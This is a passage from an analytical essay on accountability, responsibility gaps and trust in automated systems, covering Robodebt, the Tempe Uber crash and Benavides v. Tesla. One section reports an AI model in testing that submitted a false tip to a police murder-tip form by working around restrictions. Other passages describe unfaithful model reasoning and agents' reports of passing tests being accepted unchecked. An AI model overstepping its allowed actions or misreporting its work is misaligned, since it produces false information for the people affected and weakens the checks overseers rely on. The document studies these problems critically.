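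Suppose a student earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half. While out of work, she receives a benefit of A$600 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$200. She reports her income correctly and is entitled to the full benefit. The program assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, which would have reduced her benefit to A$200. It concludes that she owes A$400 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$5,200, when she owes nothing. (The benefit rates are invented, but the method is the real one.)

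The government claimed about A$1.76 billion in this way from some 433,000 people, and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023 a royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Two mothers told the commission about their sons, who had killed themselves after the government pursued them for debts.

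Several checks should have stopped Robodebt. The law based benefits on what people earned in each fortnight, and in 2014 government lawyers advised that averaging income did not comply with it. The proposal that went to cabinet the next year did not mention the problem. Officials had previously asked employers for pay records when the figures did not match, but under the scheme recipients had to find their own payslips, sometimes from years before. This removed the step where an official might have noticed that a debt was false.

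Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, and from 2017 its members ruled in individual cases that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. The rulings were unpublished and did not bind other cases, so the government could cancel one person's debt and keep claiming from everyone else. The ombudsman investigated in 2017 but did not settle whether the scheme was lawful, and the royal commission found that officials had misled him. The government did not concede that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful until November 2019, when a recipient named Deanna Amato took her case to the Federal Court. A settlement in 2021 cancelled the debts, returned the money and added A$112 million in compensation.

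People needed officials to justify their conduct, and they needed a forum that could get the facts and stop the scheme as a whole. No one needed a better explanation of the program. Explainability did help the critics, who could see what was wrong with averaging as soon as they learned of it. If the program had used an opaque neural network instead, they might have needed years of data to prove that the debts were false. But the government kept sending notices for almost three years after the method became a public scandal, because knowing the rule didn't give people the power to stop the scheme.

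### A false tip to the police

Conversely, an incident in Philadelphia suggests that people or organisations can be held accountable for some failures without an explanation of the machine. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's AI models, filled in a form on a police website for tips about unsolved murders, indicating that the sender might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks and carry them out on randomly selected web pages. The tip was false, but it was marked as spam in the site's records and never reached the police.

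Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police complained that nobody had informed them for months. The department called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said that technology companies must take all appropriate steps to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

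Anthropic could answer these complaints without explaining the network. The delay depended on whether anyone was checking what the model did on live websites, and on how quickly they passed on what they found. Logs and staff records could settle both questions. The tip also has a fairly ordinary explanation at the level of design, which is that someone let a model that was making up its own tasks submit forms on real websites. Even with a perfect account of the network's activity as it filled in the form, the police would still ask why nobody had noticed.

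Preventing a repeat may require more explanation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the incidents it found into four types, one of which is submitting a sensitive form when the model should not have. It attributes most of the incidents to "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says it is changing its training to make this less likely, but the success of that change may depend on whether the diagnosis is right. The company also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations, which prevents false tips from those evaluations whatever caused the first one. It could do this because these were only tests. Customers who use agents to send email or make purchases can't cut them off from the internet, so they have more reason to want to know why a model goes wrong.

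The incident shows only that accountability does not always require explaining the output. The harm was small, and nobody was asking to have a decision about them reversed. Accountability was also incomplete. The police could question Anthropic and condemn what it had done, but it is unclear what consequences they could impose. They also depended on the company to tell them that the tip existed, since their own records showed only a piece of spam.

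### When the standard is in doubt

Lechterman doubts that better accountability would solve as many problems as its advocates expect. He argues that accountability is mainly a way to check whether people have complied with standards, and can't settle what those standards should be. Officials who carry out the orders of a genocidal regime are accountable to their superiors, and so are engineers who maximise profit regardless of the harm to society because their employer wants them to. A lending program might be well meant, widen access to credit and reduce defaults, and still treat some applicants unfairly. Whoever hears a full account of the program must still decide how much the unfairness matters. If many bodies issue competing standards, companies can also choose the ones that burden them least.

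This is a fair limit on what Kroll, Gillis and Simons propose, since a bank can document every choice and justify it to a regulator who cares only about the bank's solvency. But explainability has the same limit, because an applicant who learns exactly how the network weighed her postcode still has to persuade someone that postcodes shouldn't count.

Lechterman's worry fits the Philadelphia case better than Robodebt, where the law set a clear standard for calculating benefits. Accountability failed in Robodebt because officials concealed their breach of that standard, and the bodies that discovered parts of the truth could not or did not stop them. In the Philadelphia case, few people would defend sending false tips to murder investigators, but people agree much less on how closely a company should watch its agents during tests, or how soon it should report a mistake that did little harm.

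Lechterman accepts that accounts are useful even before people agree on such things, because accounts reveal problems and give people something specific to argue about. They can also help people punish obvious wrongs that no reasonable standard would permit. Anthropic didn't name the affected organisations and left out some details, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders cannot check much of its report. But the police could not object to how long Anthropic had taken to tell them about the tip until it did so.

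## Responsibility when many people contributed to the harm

The Philadelphia police could direct their complaint at one company, since Anthropic had built the model, run the test and kept the records. Responsibility is harder to settle when several organisations were involved. *From Responsibility to Reason‑Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, Mantel and colleagues, 2022) includes the example of a driverless car that kills a pedestrian. The blame might belong to the firm that built the car, the firm that supplied its laser sensor or the firm that sent it out that day, and someone would still have to decide which person at that firm should bear it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, writing about public officials in 1980, named this the problem of many hands.

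When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to hold anyone responsible for two reasons. Someone may be responsible but outsiders can't find out who, in which case better records and a more thorough investigation will help. Or no one may be responsible, because each contribution was harmless by itself or because the harm would have happened even if any one contributor had held back. Baum and colleagues add that complicated cases make it easy for companies to excuse themselves from responsibility.

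### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn while in use cause harms for which nobody is responsible, even if everyone knows who did what. The argument starts from the conditions of knowledge and control to which Coeckelbergh also appeals:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
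2. An ordinary machine comes with a specification of what it will do. If it keeps to the specification, the operator has control and answers for the result. If it doesn't, the manufacturer answers.
3. A machine that keeps learning during use changes the rules it follows, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given situation.
4. Neither of them therefore has the knowledge and control that responsibility requires.
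5. Society will not give up such machines, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic patterns. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a business meeting. The manufacturer can point out that the lift has altered its own settings since it left the factory. Because the lift learns by trial and error, some errors are normal and do not indicate a defect.

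The third premise is weaker than it looks, because a manufacturer that cannot predict a particular error may still predict that errors of that kind will happen. Anyone who sells a thousand learning lifts can expect some of them to strand people, and could program them to stop experimenting once a passenger has waited five minutes. Matthias replies that a statistical fact does not guarantee against errors, so it does not determine who is responsible. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls this a different point. Yet this is the point that matters in most cases, because people often deserve blame for taking a risk even when they did not choose the outcome.

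That leaves a smaller gap, made up of harms of a kind nobody could have anticipated and harms that people anticipated, reduced as far as they could, and then accepted. Baum and colleagues imagine a hiring program that is the least biased anyone could build but still treats a few applicants unfairly. Its developers did their best, so it is hard to blame them for that unfairness.

### What is missing when nobody is responsible

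Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* that the phrase "responsibility gap" conflates four problems. In a culpability gap, people contributed to a wrong but each has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame. In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their conduct to one another, as when a doctor relies on a program's diagnosis and can't explain it to her patient. A public accountability gap exists when officials cannot explain a decision to the public, perhaps because a private contractor's analysts made the important choices. An active responsibility gap exists when engineers or managers are unaware of their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it.

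Explaining a system's outputs would help with some of these gaps much more than others. It could close most of the doctor's gap, but it would do little about a manager who thinks only of a system's technical benefits. It could even confirm a culpability gap by showing that nobody could have foreseen the failure. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that complex organisations can produce gaps without machine learning. Robodebt, which only averaged people's incomes, is an example.

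Some philosophers doubt that responsibility gaps are a problem. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, asks the pessimists to say more precisely when gaps arise and why anyone should worry about them. People already live with harms that are nobody's fault, and Matthias himself mentions that taxes and insurance spread the cost of such accidents. Champagne (2025), in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, replies that indifference to a responsibility gap makes no more sense than a calamity that bothers nobody. This dispute is largely about words, since Königs could drop "gap" and still ask why every harm needs someone to blame.

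Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technology, so people can still demand answers and correct what went wrong even when the older conditions for blame are not met. He may be right about demanding answers, but that does not establish that anyone deserves punishment.

Baum and colleagues give the best reply to the sceptics by comparing two women. April, who is black, applies for a management post, and a fully automated program ranks her last because of her race and sex. Berta is harmed in a natural disaster. If the responsibility gap is real, neither woman has anyone to blame. Yet April seems to have a claim to an apology and amends that Berta lacks, because many people set up the program that harmed her, while nobody caused the disaster.

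The comparison supports a duty to answer and make amends more clearly than it supports blame, because a company can apologise and pay compensation even if none of its employees was at fault. Kiener (2022) asks whether people could close a gap simply by declaring that they take responsibility, and concludes that doing so can make them answerable, even after the harm. April could then question whoever took responsibility, but that person would not be guilty.

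### Giving the system's reasons to the person who decides

Baum and colleagues would close the responsibility gap by having a person make each important decision and giving that person the system's reasons. In their example, a human resources manager called Herbert receives a program's recommendations and decides which applicants to reject. He is responsible for doing something only if he is in a position to know that he is doing it. Someone who switches on a light and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is responsible for switching on the light but not for the electrocution. Similarly, if Herbert follows an officially accredited program that is secretly biased, he knows that he is rejecting an applicant called April but not that he is discriminating against her.

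Suppose the program instead reported that April's college, hobbies and postcode had counted heavily against her. Herbert might notice that the college is historically black and check how the program rated similar candidates. He could then see that following the recommendation might be racial discrimination, and April could fairly blame him if he followed it anyway.

A hiring program's reasons matter most when it disagrees with the person using it. In Baum and colleagues' example, Herbert has put April among his top three candidates and the program has not. The program may be biased, or it may have found that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without its reasons, Herbert can't tell which, so it would be arbitrary either to follow the program or to overrule it. They conclude that an unexplained recommendation is pointless when it agrees with Herbert and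 undermines his responsibility when it doesn't.

This dilemma is too simple, because agreement can rightly make Herbert more confident, and a good record can make it reasonable to follow a program he doesn't understand. Baum and colleagues accept the point about records, but reply that the person and the program may have equally good records, and that success in hiring is hard to measure. Their reply is fair, because an employer, like the bank, rarely learns whether its rejections were right.

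The larger difficulty is ensuring that the reasons are faithful, as Baum and colleagues require. The experiments with planted hints found that language models often leave a real influence out of their written reasoning. If the program omits April's postcode from its reasons, Herbert will appear to have the knowledge that makes him responsible when he does not. The proposal also needs time, and Baum and colleagues accept that a driverless car may have to act too fast for an explained handover. They allow that it may be right to leave the responsibility gap open if such cars are clearly safer than human drivers, but they refuse to make the same exception for autonomous weapons.

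### Control without a supervisor

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose two conditions for keeping people in control, and so responsible, without having to approve each output. Under the tracking condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. A car meets this condition if it slows down where a child might run out, and would drive differently if the circumstances gave people reason to want that. Under the tracing condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must recognise that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

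On this account, a car with nobody inside can be under meaningful human control, and a person with her finger on a stop button may lack that control if she doesn't know when the machine is likely to fail. The knowledge required is more general than what Herbert needs, and an engineer could get much of it from tests. Baum and colleagues note this difference and point out that both conditions can be met without explainability.

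Tracking does not specify whose reasons the car should respond to, so somebody has to decide. A fleet owner wants the car to make short journeys, while a pedestrian wants it to keep its distance. Tracing may fail in a large company where one team knows the software and another knows the streets. That would be a good reason to keep the car off the road, but it does not determine whom to blame if the company deploys it anyway.

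### Responsibility without fault

Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, drops the requirement that a responsible person must have intended or foreseen anything. He is concerned with harms that result from many actions, none of them wrong in itself. His method borrows from the training of neural networks, in which the error in the output travels back through the layers:

1. Identify the harmful outcome that the group produced.
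2. Identify the network of people, organisations and programs whose actions caused it.
3. Treat every member of the network as equally and fully responsible, unless there is reason to make an exception.
4. Change how the members behave, through laws, codes of conduct and incentives.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

Members who show that they were not involved escape responsibility. Ideally, the rule prevents the harm, because everyone knows it in advance, knows that the others know it, and so has a reason to restrain them.

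Two Dutch court cases illustrate the method. Dutch law allows two cyclists to ride side by side. When a third joined a pair, the Supreme Court ruled in 1948 that all three were fully responsible, because each could easily have corrected the violation. The law also allowed three boats to moor side by side on a certain river. When a fourth tied up beside them, the court ruled in 1931 that only the fourth was responsible, because the other three could not easily move.

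One objection is that it is unfair to hold people responsible when they did nothing wrong. Floridi accepts that this is sometimes tragic, but argues that advance notice makes it fairer and that the purpose is to prevent harm, not to punish. This argument is convincing for the cyclists, who knew the rule and could drop back, but less convincing for someone who labelled training images for the company that made a car's sensor. She belongs to the causal network, but she may have had no warning and no way to prevent a collision. The reasoning about the boats would excuse her, but the method would then depend on judging what each person could have done, which is close to the judgement of fault it was supposed to avoid.

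Another objection is that if everyone is fully responsible, no particular person has to act. Floridi expects the opposite, because the more people could be held responsible, the more likely it is that one of them will urge caution. But he admits that reckless members may rely on careful ones to prevent harm, as happens on motorways. He proposes adding individual responsibilities and incentives, some in proportion to each member's ability to avoid the harm. For the car, that would mean naming the company that must withdraw faulty software, and probably the person there who can order the withdrawal.

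| Proposal | Who is responsible | What they must know | Must someone explain individual outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baum and colleagues | The person who accepts or rejects each output | The system's reasons for that output | Yes, before the decision |
| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | At least one person who designs or uses the system | What the system can do and its likely effects | No, if tests and training provide this knowledge |
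| Floridi | Everyone who contributed causally | That the rule applies to them | No, though a repair may depend on finding the cause |

### Explanations that shift the blame

Explanations can also direct blame at the wrong target. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2022) argues that post-hoc explanations may make it harder to hold developers responsible. People tend to blame others for their reasons for acting. A program that gives reasons appears to act on them, so it looks like a suitable target for blame. Explanations may also make the program seem more capable, which tends to increase blame.

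The person a decision is about may also be blamed for it. If a bank tells a rejected loan applicant that she would have been approved with less debt, the outcome may seem to be under her control. If she then doesn't reduce her debt, the next rejection looks like her own fault, even if the bank's threshold was unfair. Lima and colleagues warn that companies, which choose the explanations they give, could use them to distance themselves from their own decisions.

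The evidence for these effects is indirect. Lima and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed programs that made bail decisions about as much as they blamed human judges, and others in which people trusted explanations too much. Researchers could test the effects more directly by describing the same harmful decision to people with and without an explanation, and asking how they would divide the blame between the program, its developers and the person the decision was about.

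Even so, a company can easily reduce the risk. Its letter can say "we count recent late payments heavily, and this decided your case" instead of "the system determined that you are high-risk", which makes clear who is responsible for the criterion. Lima and colleagues recommend that explanations should not emphasise the program's agency, that developers should prefer interpretable models, and that governments should impose binding rules instead of relying on companies to regulate themselves.

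### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, used the car's logs to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in its 2019 report.

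| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The laser sensor detected her, and the software classified her as an unknown object |
| 2.6 | After switching several times between these labels, the software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent, but delayed its response |
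| 0.2 | The delay ended, an alert sounded and the car began to slow |
| 0.02 | Vasquez took hold of the steering wheel |

Investigators learned from these records that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, and that its designers had made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not tell that she was moving into the car's path. The designers had added the one-second delay because they worried about false alarms. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving. People had made all these choices, and investigators could identify those choices without knowing why a network mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle.

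The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was Vasquez's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also found that Uber had contributed by assessing the risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. The other contributing factors were Arizona's insufficient oversight of the tests and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one.

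Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. A county prosecutor found in 2019 no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to a car's crumple zone, the part that crumples in a collision to protect the driver. An operator who had little control can absorb the blame for a harm, which protects the system and the company behind it.

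The comparison fits Vasquez only partly. She knew her job was to watch the road and could have done it, so she bears some of the blame. But Uber's safety plan depended on one person staying alert while a machine did nearly all the driving, and people are bad at this. The experiments with recruiters suggest that such lapses become more likely as a system improves.

The three proposals lead to different conclusions about the crash. Baum and colleagues call the operator the most obvious, though not the only, candidate for responsibility, but no explanation could have helped her in the fifth of a second between the alert and the impact. The car failed the tracking condition because its software responded badly to a pedestrian in its path, the strongest reason for a car to brake. Whether it met the tracing condition depends on whether anyone at Uber understood both the delay in the software and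 how little the operators were watching. Floridi's method would assign responsibility to Uber and Arizona as well as Vasquez. It would also assign responsibility to Herzberg, because her crossing was one of the causes, unless someone made an exception for her.

### How a jury divided the fault

A civil jury can divide responsibility in a way that a criminal verdict cannot. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

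In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami decided in August 2025 that the driver, McGee, bore 67 per cent of the fault and Tesla 33 per cent. The jury set compensatory damages at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against the company. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

Tesla argued that the driver, McGee, was solely to blame because he had taken his eyes off the road and was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. The jury could weigh these arguments without learning how the car's network had processed the junction. The car's records of the crash were more important. Tesla had said it could not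 find key data, but an expert for the plaintiffs recovered them from the car's computer.

The jury's percentages are better understood as a judgement about how far each party fell short of what it owed to other people than as a measure of how much each party caused. If McGee had watched the road, or if Autopilot had not been available there, the crash might not have happened, so each contribution may have been necessary. Judging that shortfall doesn't require anyone to have predicted the particular crash.

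### A claimed impossibility

Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, claim to prove that nobody can divide responsibility legitimately once people work with sufficiently autonomous agents. Their theorem concerns loops in which people and AI agents influence one another, for example when a doctor acts on a program's advice and her decisions feed back into the program. Each participant receives a share of responsibility for every type of outcome, under four axioms:

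1. **Attributability:** only participants whose actions affected the probability of the outcome receive a share.
2. **Foreseeability:** no participant's share is larger than the probability of the outcome given what she did and knew.
3. **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches some minimum size.
4. **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

An agent's autonomy is the product of two numbers between 0 and 1. One is the probability that it acts outside what its supervisor would approve, and the other is the degree to which its beliefs are independent of hers. Let Λ be the lowest such product among the agents in a loop. The central step in the proof is that, for certain outcomes that only the loop can produce, no participant can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the second axiom, no share can exceed this either. If the smallest loop has k participants, their shares add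 up to at most k(1 − Λ), which is less than 1 whenever

Λ > 1 − 1/k.

With three participants, the threshold is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, each can bear at most 0.3 of the responsibility. Together they can bear at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody.

The foreseeability axiom is implausible because it equates a person's share of responsibility with the probability of the harm. Suppose a drunk driver has a one in 10,000 chance of killing someone on her way home, and does. The axiom limits her share to 0.0001, so nearly all the responsibility is unassigned, even though no AI is involved. The *Benavides* verdict also violates the axiom, since it assigned McGee 67 per cent of the responsibility and the chance that he would cause a death by reaching for his phone was far lower. People usually ask whether that kind of harm was foreseeable and whether the risk was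 unreasonable, and the answer to both can be yes even when the harm is rare.

Rare harms are also a problem for the other half of the result. Tibebu and Shemtaga say that a legitimate division always exists below the threshold, but their proof assumes that the participants' probabilities add up to at least 1. The drunk driver's case shows that they may add up to less.

The central step in the proof is also doubtful. It infers that participants cannot foresee the outcome because they have little information about what an agent will do. But people can foresee a common outcome without such information. If a hospital has far too few ventilators, its doctors can be nearly certain that some patients will die, however the agent allocates them. Tibebu and Shemtaga also report that 3,000 simulated systems behaved as the theorem predicts, but they acknowledge that this tests only whether the model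 is consistent. The simulations calculated the unassigned share with the theorem's own formula.

Which axiom to give up depends on the purpose of assigning responsibility. The contradiction does not depend on non-vacuity. Königs could give up completeness and accept that some harm is no one's responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga calculate that requiring shares to add up to only γ would raise the threshold to 1 − γ/k. They also accept that the impossibility disappears if attributability applies to the group as a whole. Floridi's rule abandons both foreseeability and completeness, since three cyclists who are each fully responsible have shares that add up to 3. The smallest change would be to replace the numerical limit in the second axiom with a requirement that people could reasonably have foreseen a harm of that kind.

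Tibebu and Shemtaga add that no amount of explanation, transparency or auditing can remove the impossibility at a fixed level of autonomy. However, their measure of autonomy, Λ, is lower when a supervisor can follow the agent's beliefs. An explanation that makes the agent easier to follow therefore lowers Λ, and may bring it below the threshold. The theorem is therefore no reason to think that explanations are useless.

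### Approving what nobody has read

In many software companies, AI agents write changes to a program, automated tests check them, and a person must approve each change before release. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (Romanchuk and Bondar, 2026) describes how this process can create a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision takes effect although nobody had both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it.

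Suppose agents produce 400 code changes a day and a reviewer can properly understand only 20. In an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each change, so she checks that the tests passed and clicks "approve". Romanchuk and Bondar call this ritual review. The records look the same as if she had studied the code, so an investigator who later asks who approved a harmful change will find her name.

More tests may make matters worse. They catch some faults, but they also give the reviewer more passing results to look at instead of the code. Romanchuk and Bondar describe a pattern in which coordinating software searches an agent's report for the words "tests: pass" and treats them as proof that the tests ran. Written explanations could have a similar effect if the reviewer reads the agent's summary and skips the change itself. An explanation that speeds up real checking, as the coloured line did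 in the maze experiments, would raise H, but a company can also raise G by running more agents.

Romanchuk and Bondar derive all this from assumptions and say that the argument needs no measurements. But a company could plant errors to test whether reviewers really stop reading, and at what pace of changes. Much also depends on their assumption that nobody is responsible for the changes as a batch. A manager who lets agents release 400 changes a day when her staff can read 20 has made a decision she can understand, so she can be responsible for that policy even though the reviewer cannot answer for every change.

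Romanchuk and Bondar recommend that companies either redraw the boundaries of decisions or make someone responsible for whole batches or systems. That person would need to know how often unread changes cause failures and have the power to stop releases. If the company keeps individual approval instead, the reviewer becomes a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for failures they had little control over.

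## Trust in systems that are not understood

A manager who releases code that nobody has read relies on the agents that wrote it. A passenger in a driverless taxi relies on its software, and an applicant has to rely on her bank's network. None of them can follow what the system does. Work on explainable AI often assumes that explanations will lead people to trust such systems. Others argue that people trust many things they don't understand because they trust the institutions that check them.

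### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the philosopher Annette Baier separated trust from mere reliance by noting that only someone who trusts can be betrayed. A person whose alarm clock fails may be late and annoyed, but she is disappointed rather than betrayed, because she only relied on the clock. People who constantly watch and constrain others may rely on them without trusting them.

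People can trust a person or institution that is not trustworthy, as did those who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, an example used by the philosopher Onora O'Neill. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life," she said in a talk transcribed by VoiceTube. The sensible aim is to trust the trustworthy but not others, which requires judging whether people are competent, honest and reliable in the matter at hand.

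Governments have the same reason to aim at trustworthiness first. Suppose one lender's program wrongly refuses 2 per cent of good applicants and another's 20 per cent. A campaign that raised public trust in both programs would harm the second lender's customers, and a scandal that lowered trust in both would drive people away from the first lender. A good rule would lead people to trust the first lender more than the second. *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jacovi and colleagues, calls trust "warranted" when the system's trustworthiness causes it. Experimenters can test for this by making a system worse and seeing whether people trust it less. By this standard, explanations help only if a bad system's explanations give people less confidence than a good system's do.

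### Bryson's case against trusting machines

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson (2018) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that it is a mistake to talk of trusting AI, because nobody can. She defines trust as a relationship between peers in which one party believes the other's promises without knowing for certain what the other will do. She describes AI as a set of techniques for building software, so only other software could be its peer, and software doesn't trust anything.

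Bryson argues that nobody should need to trust an AI system. Engineers can establish how likely a system is to do its task, and companies can keep records that show who did what and why. People have held banks and governments to account this way for centuries, even though their employees' brains are harder to inspect than any program.

The definition is narrow, since it excludes a patient's trust in her surgeon, who is hardly her peer, and the trust small children have in their parents before they know what a promise is. Ferrario and Loi (2022), in *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, define trust more broadly as relying on something with little or no monitoring. A doctor who relies on a diagnostic program but has stopped checking its results therefore trusts it. Her trust is justified if she has studied the program's past errors, but not if she just likes its interface.

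Ferrario and Loi's definition is more helpful for deciding whether a hospital may stop checking a program, since it directs attention to the evidence for stopping. Baier's is more helpful after a failure, because only people can betray a patient. Bryson worries about companies that would blame the software for harm they had caused, and calls AI systems with legal personhood "the ultimate shell company".

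Anyone who relies on records still has to trust the people who keep them. The applicant has not measured the error rate of the bank's program herself, so she must believe the bank's figure or an auditor's. According to Bryson, after driverless cars caused deaths, the world learned within a week what the cars had perceived and why they acted as they did. But the plaintiffs in *Benavides* had to recover key crash data themselves.

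### Public trust as trust in regulation

Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, argue that public trust in AI depends on institutions of this kind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Most people are subject to AI systems they never chose. They often don't know when they encounter one, and they could not assess them all.
2. In complex societies, people cope with such ignorance by trusting a system of rules and sanctions instead of judging each person or product.
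3. They come to trust that system when they can see that it has rules, that someone has the power to enforce them, and that offenders face penalties.
4. AI has lacked such a system, and that is why the public distrusts it.
5. Governments should therefore build one and enforce it visibly. Explaining AI to the public is no substitute.

Knowles and Richards propose that companies document each system in a standard form and that expert auditors decide whether it is fit for use. Regulators would publicise the harmful systems they had removed. Knowles and Richards expect explanations to reduce public trust, by implying that citizens must judge for themselves which systems are safe.

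The fourth step is the weakest. Knowles and Richards support it mainly with sociological theory, and they mention other sources of distrust, including old stories about machines escaping control and marketing that presents AI as magic. Better regulation might not reassure people who distrust AI for those reasons.

What people can see of regulation may differ from what regulators do. Passengers could see that regulators had certified the Boeing 737 MAX, but not what its manuals left out. Gresham College's *What makes a Good Auditor?* argues that audits deserve to be associated with trust only if they reveal who is trustworthy and who isn't. A regulator that advertises its certificates but rarely refuses one might raise trust without justifying it.

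Knowles and Richards also keep a strict requirement of explainability. They say an AI system should take no part in a decision if nobody can explain to the relevant experts how it reaches that decision. The explanations would go to auditors instead of the public. This rule would exclude the bank's opaque network, however well the regulator enforced everything else.

### Regulators that cannot explain the system

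Some people would relax the explainability requirement by comparing AI with medicines or aircraft, which most people use without understanding. Herrera and Calderón (2025), in *Opacity as a Feature, Not a Flaw*, argue similarly that citizens can trust vaccines without knowing any biochemistry. But experts usually understand a good deal about how these technologies work. The comparison therefore supports trust in an opaque AI system only if regulators can establish that it is safe without being able to explain it themselves.

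It is sometimes possible to trust a system without understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. But this kind of trust requires that regulators can observe failures and that the product doesn't change after they approve it. A bank's automated lending system doesn't meet the first condition when it wrongly refuses a loan, because no one can observe whether the applicant would have repaid it.

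Software also changes, and an update may come before a fleet of cars has met the 300,000 pedestrians the earlier calculation required. If the fleet meets only 100,000 between updates and detects them all, the regulator can be 95 per cent confident only that each version misses fewer than about one in 33,000. To combine the records of three versions, the regulator needs reason to think they fail at similar rates. An explanation of what each update changed might provide it. A regulator with a short record therefore needs explanations more than a regulator with decades of data does.

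Knowles and Richards propose a store of precedents, like case law, that would show regulators which systems others had judged trustworthy. Experts could start it with hypothetical cases. The precedents would help regulators be consistent, but hypothetical cases can't show how often real systems fail.

If nobody knows why a neural network failed, the regulator can withdraw it but can't tell which other networks have the same fault. By contrast, when investigators trace a plane crash to a faulty part, the regulator can order airlines to replace that part in every similar aircraft. Public trust in aviation rests partly on the belief that investigators usually find the cause of a crash.

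### What experiments on trust have found

Explanations make people say they trust a system more, but the link is weak. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between explainability and trust, which accounts for only about 4 per cent of the variation in trust.

Individual experiments can find larger effects. In *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* (2025), people handled simulated loan applications with AI systems of different quality and rated their trust on a five-point scale. Average trust was 2.98 without explanations, 3.51 with basic ones, 3.87 with ones adapted to the context and 4.22 with interactive ones. Novices responded most to being given an explanation, while experts' trust better matched the quality of each system. Bank customers are mostly novices,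 so an explanation might reassure them whether or not the program deserved their trust.

Other research suggests that people's trust in a system depends on who made it. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents used a tool that estimated their carbon footprints. The residents valued the detailed explanation of its calculations, but this explanation did little to change how they felt about the tool. They trusted it largely because they knew it was made by researchers rather than a company seeking profit.

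*Social Explainability of AI* (2022) compared technical explanations with "social" ones, which describe the institutions around a system. People with low digital literacy trusted the system least when they received only technical explanations, and social explanations worked best for them. Among people with high digital literacy, more technical information was associated with more trust. Across all participants, combining the two kinds of explanation seemed to build more trust than social explanations alone.

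These results partly support Knowles and Richards, but information about institutions is not the same as a certificate from a regulator. A direct test would give people a good loan program or a bad one, with an explanation, a certificate, both or neither. The certifier would have to examine the programs and sometimes refuse to certify one. The better safeguard would produce the larger difference between trust in the good program and trust in the bad one, even if it produced less trust overall.

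### Trusting a doctor who can doubt the program

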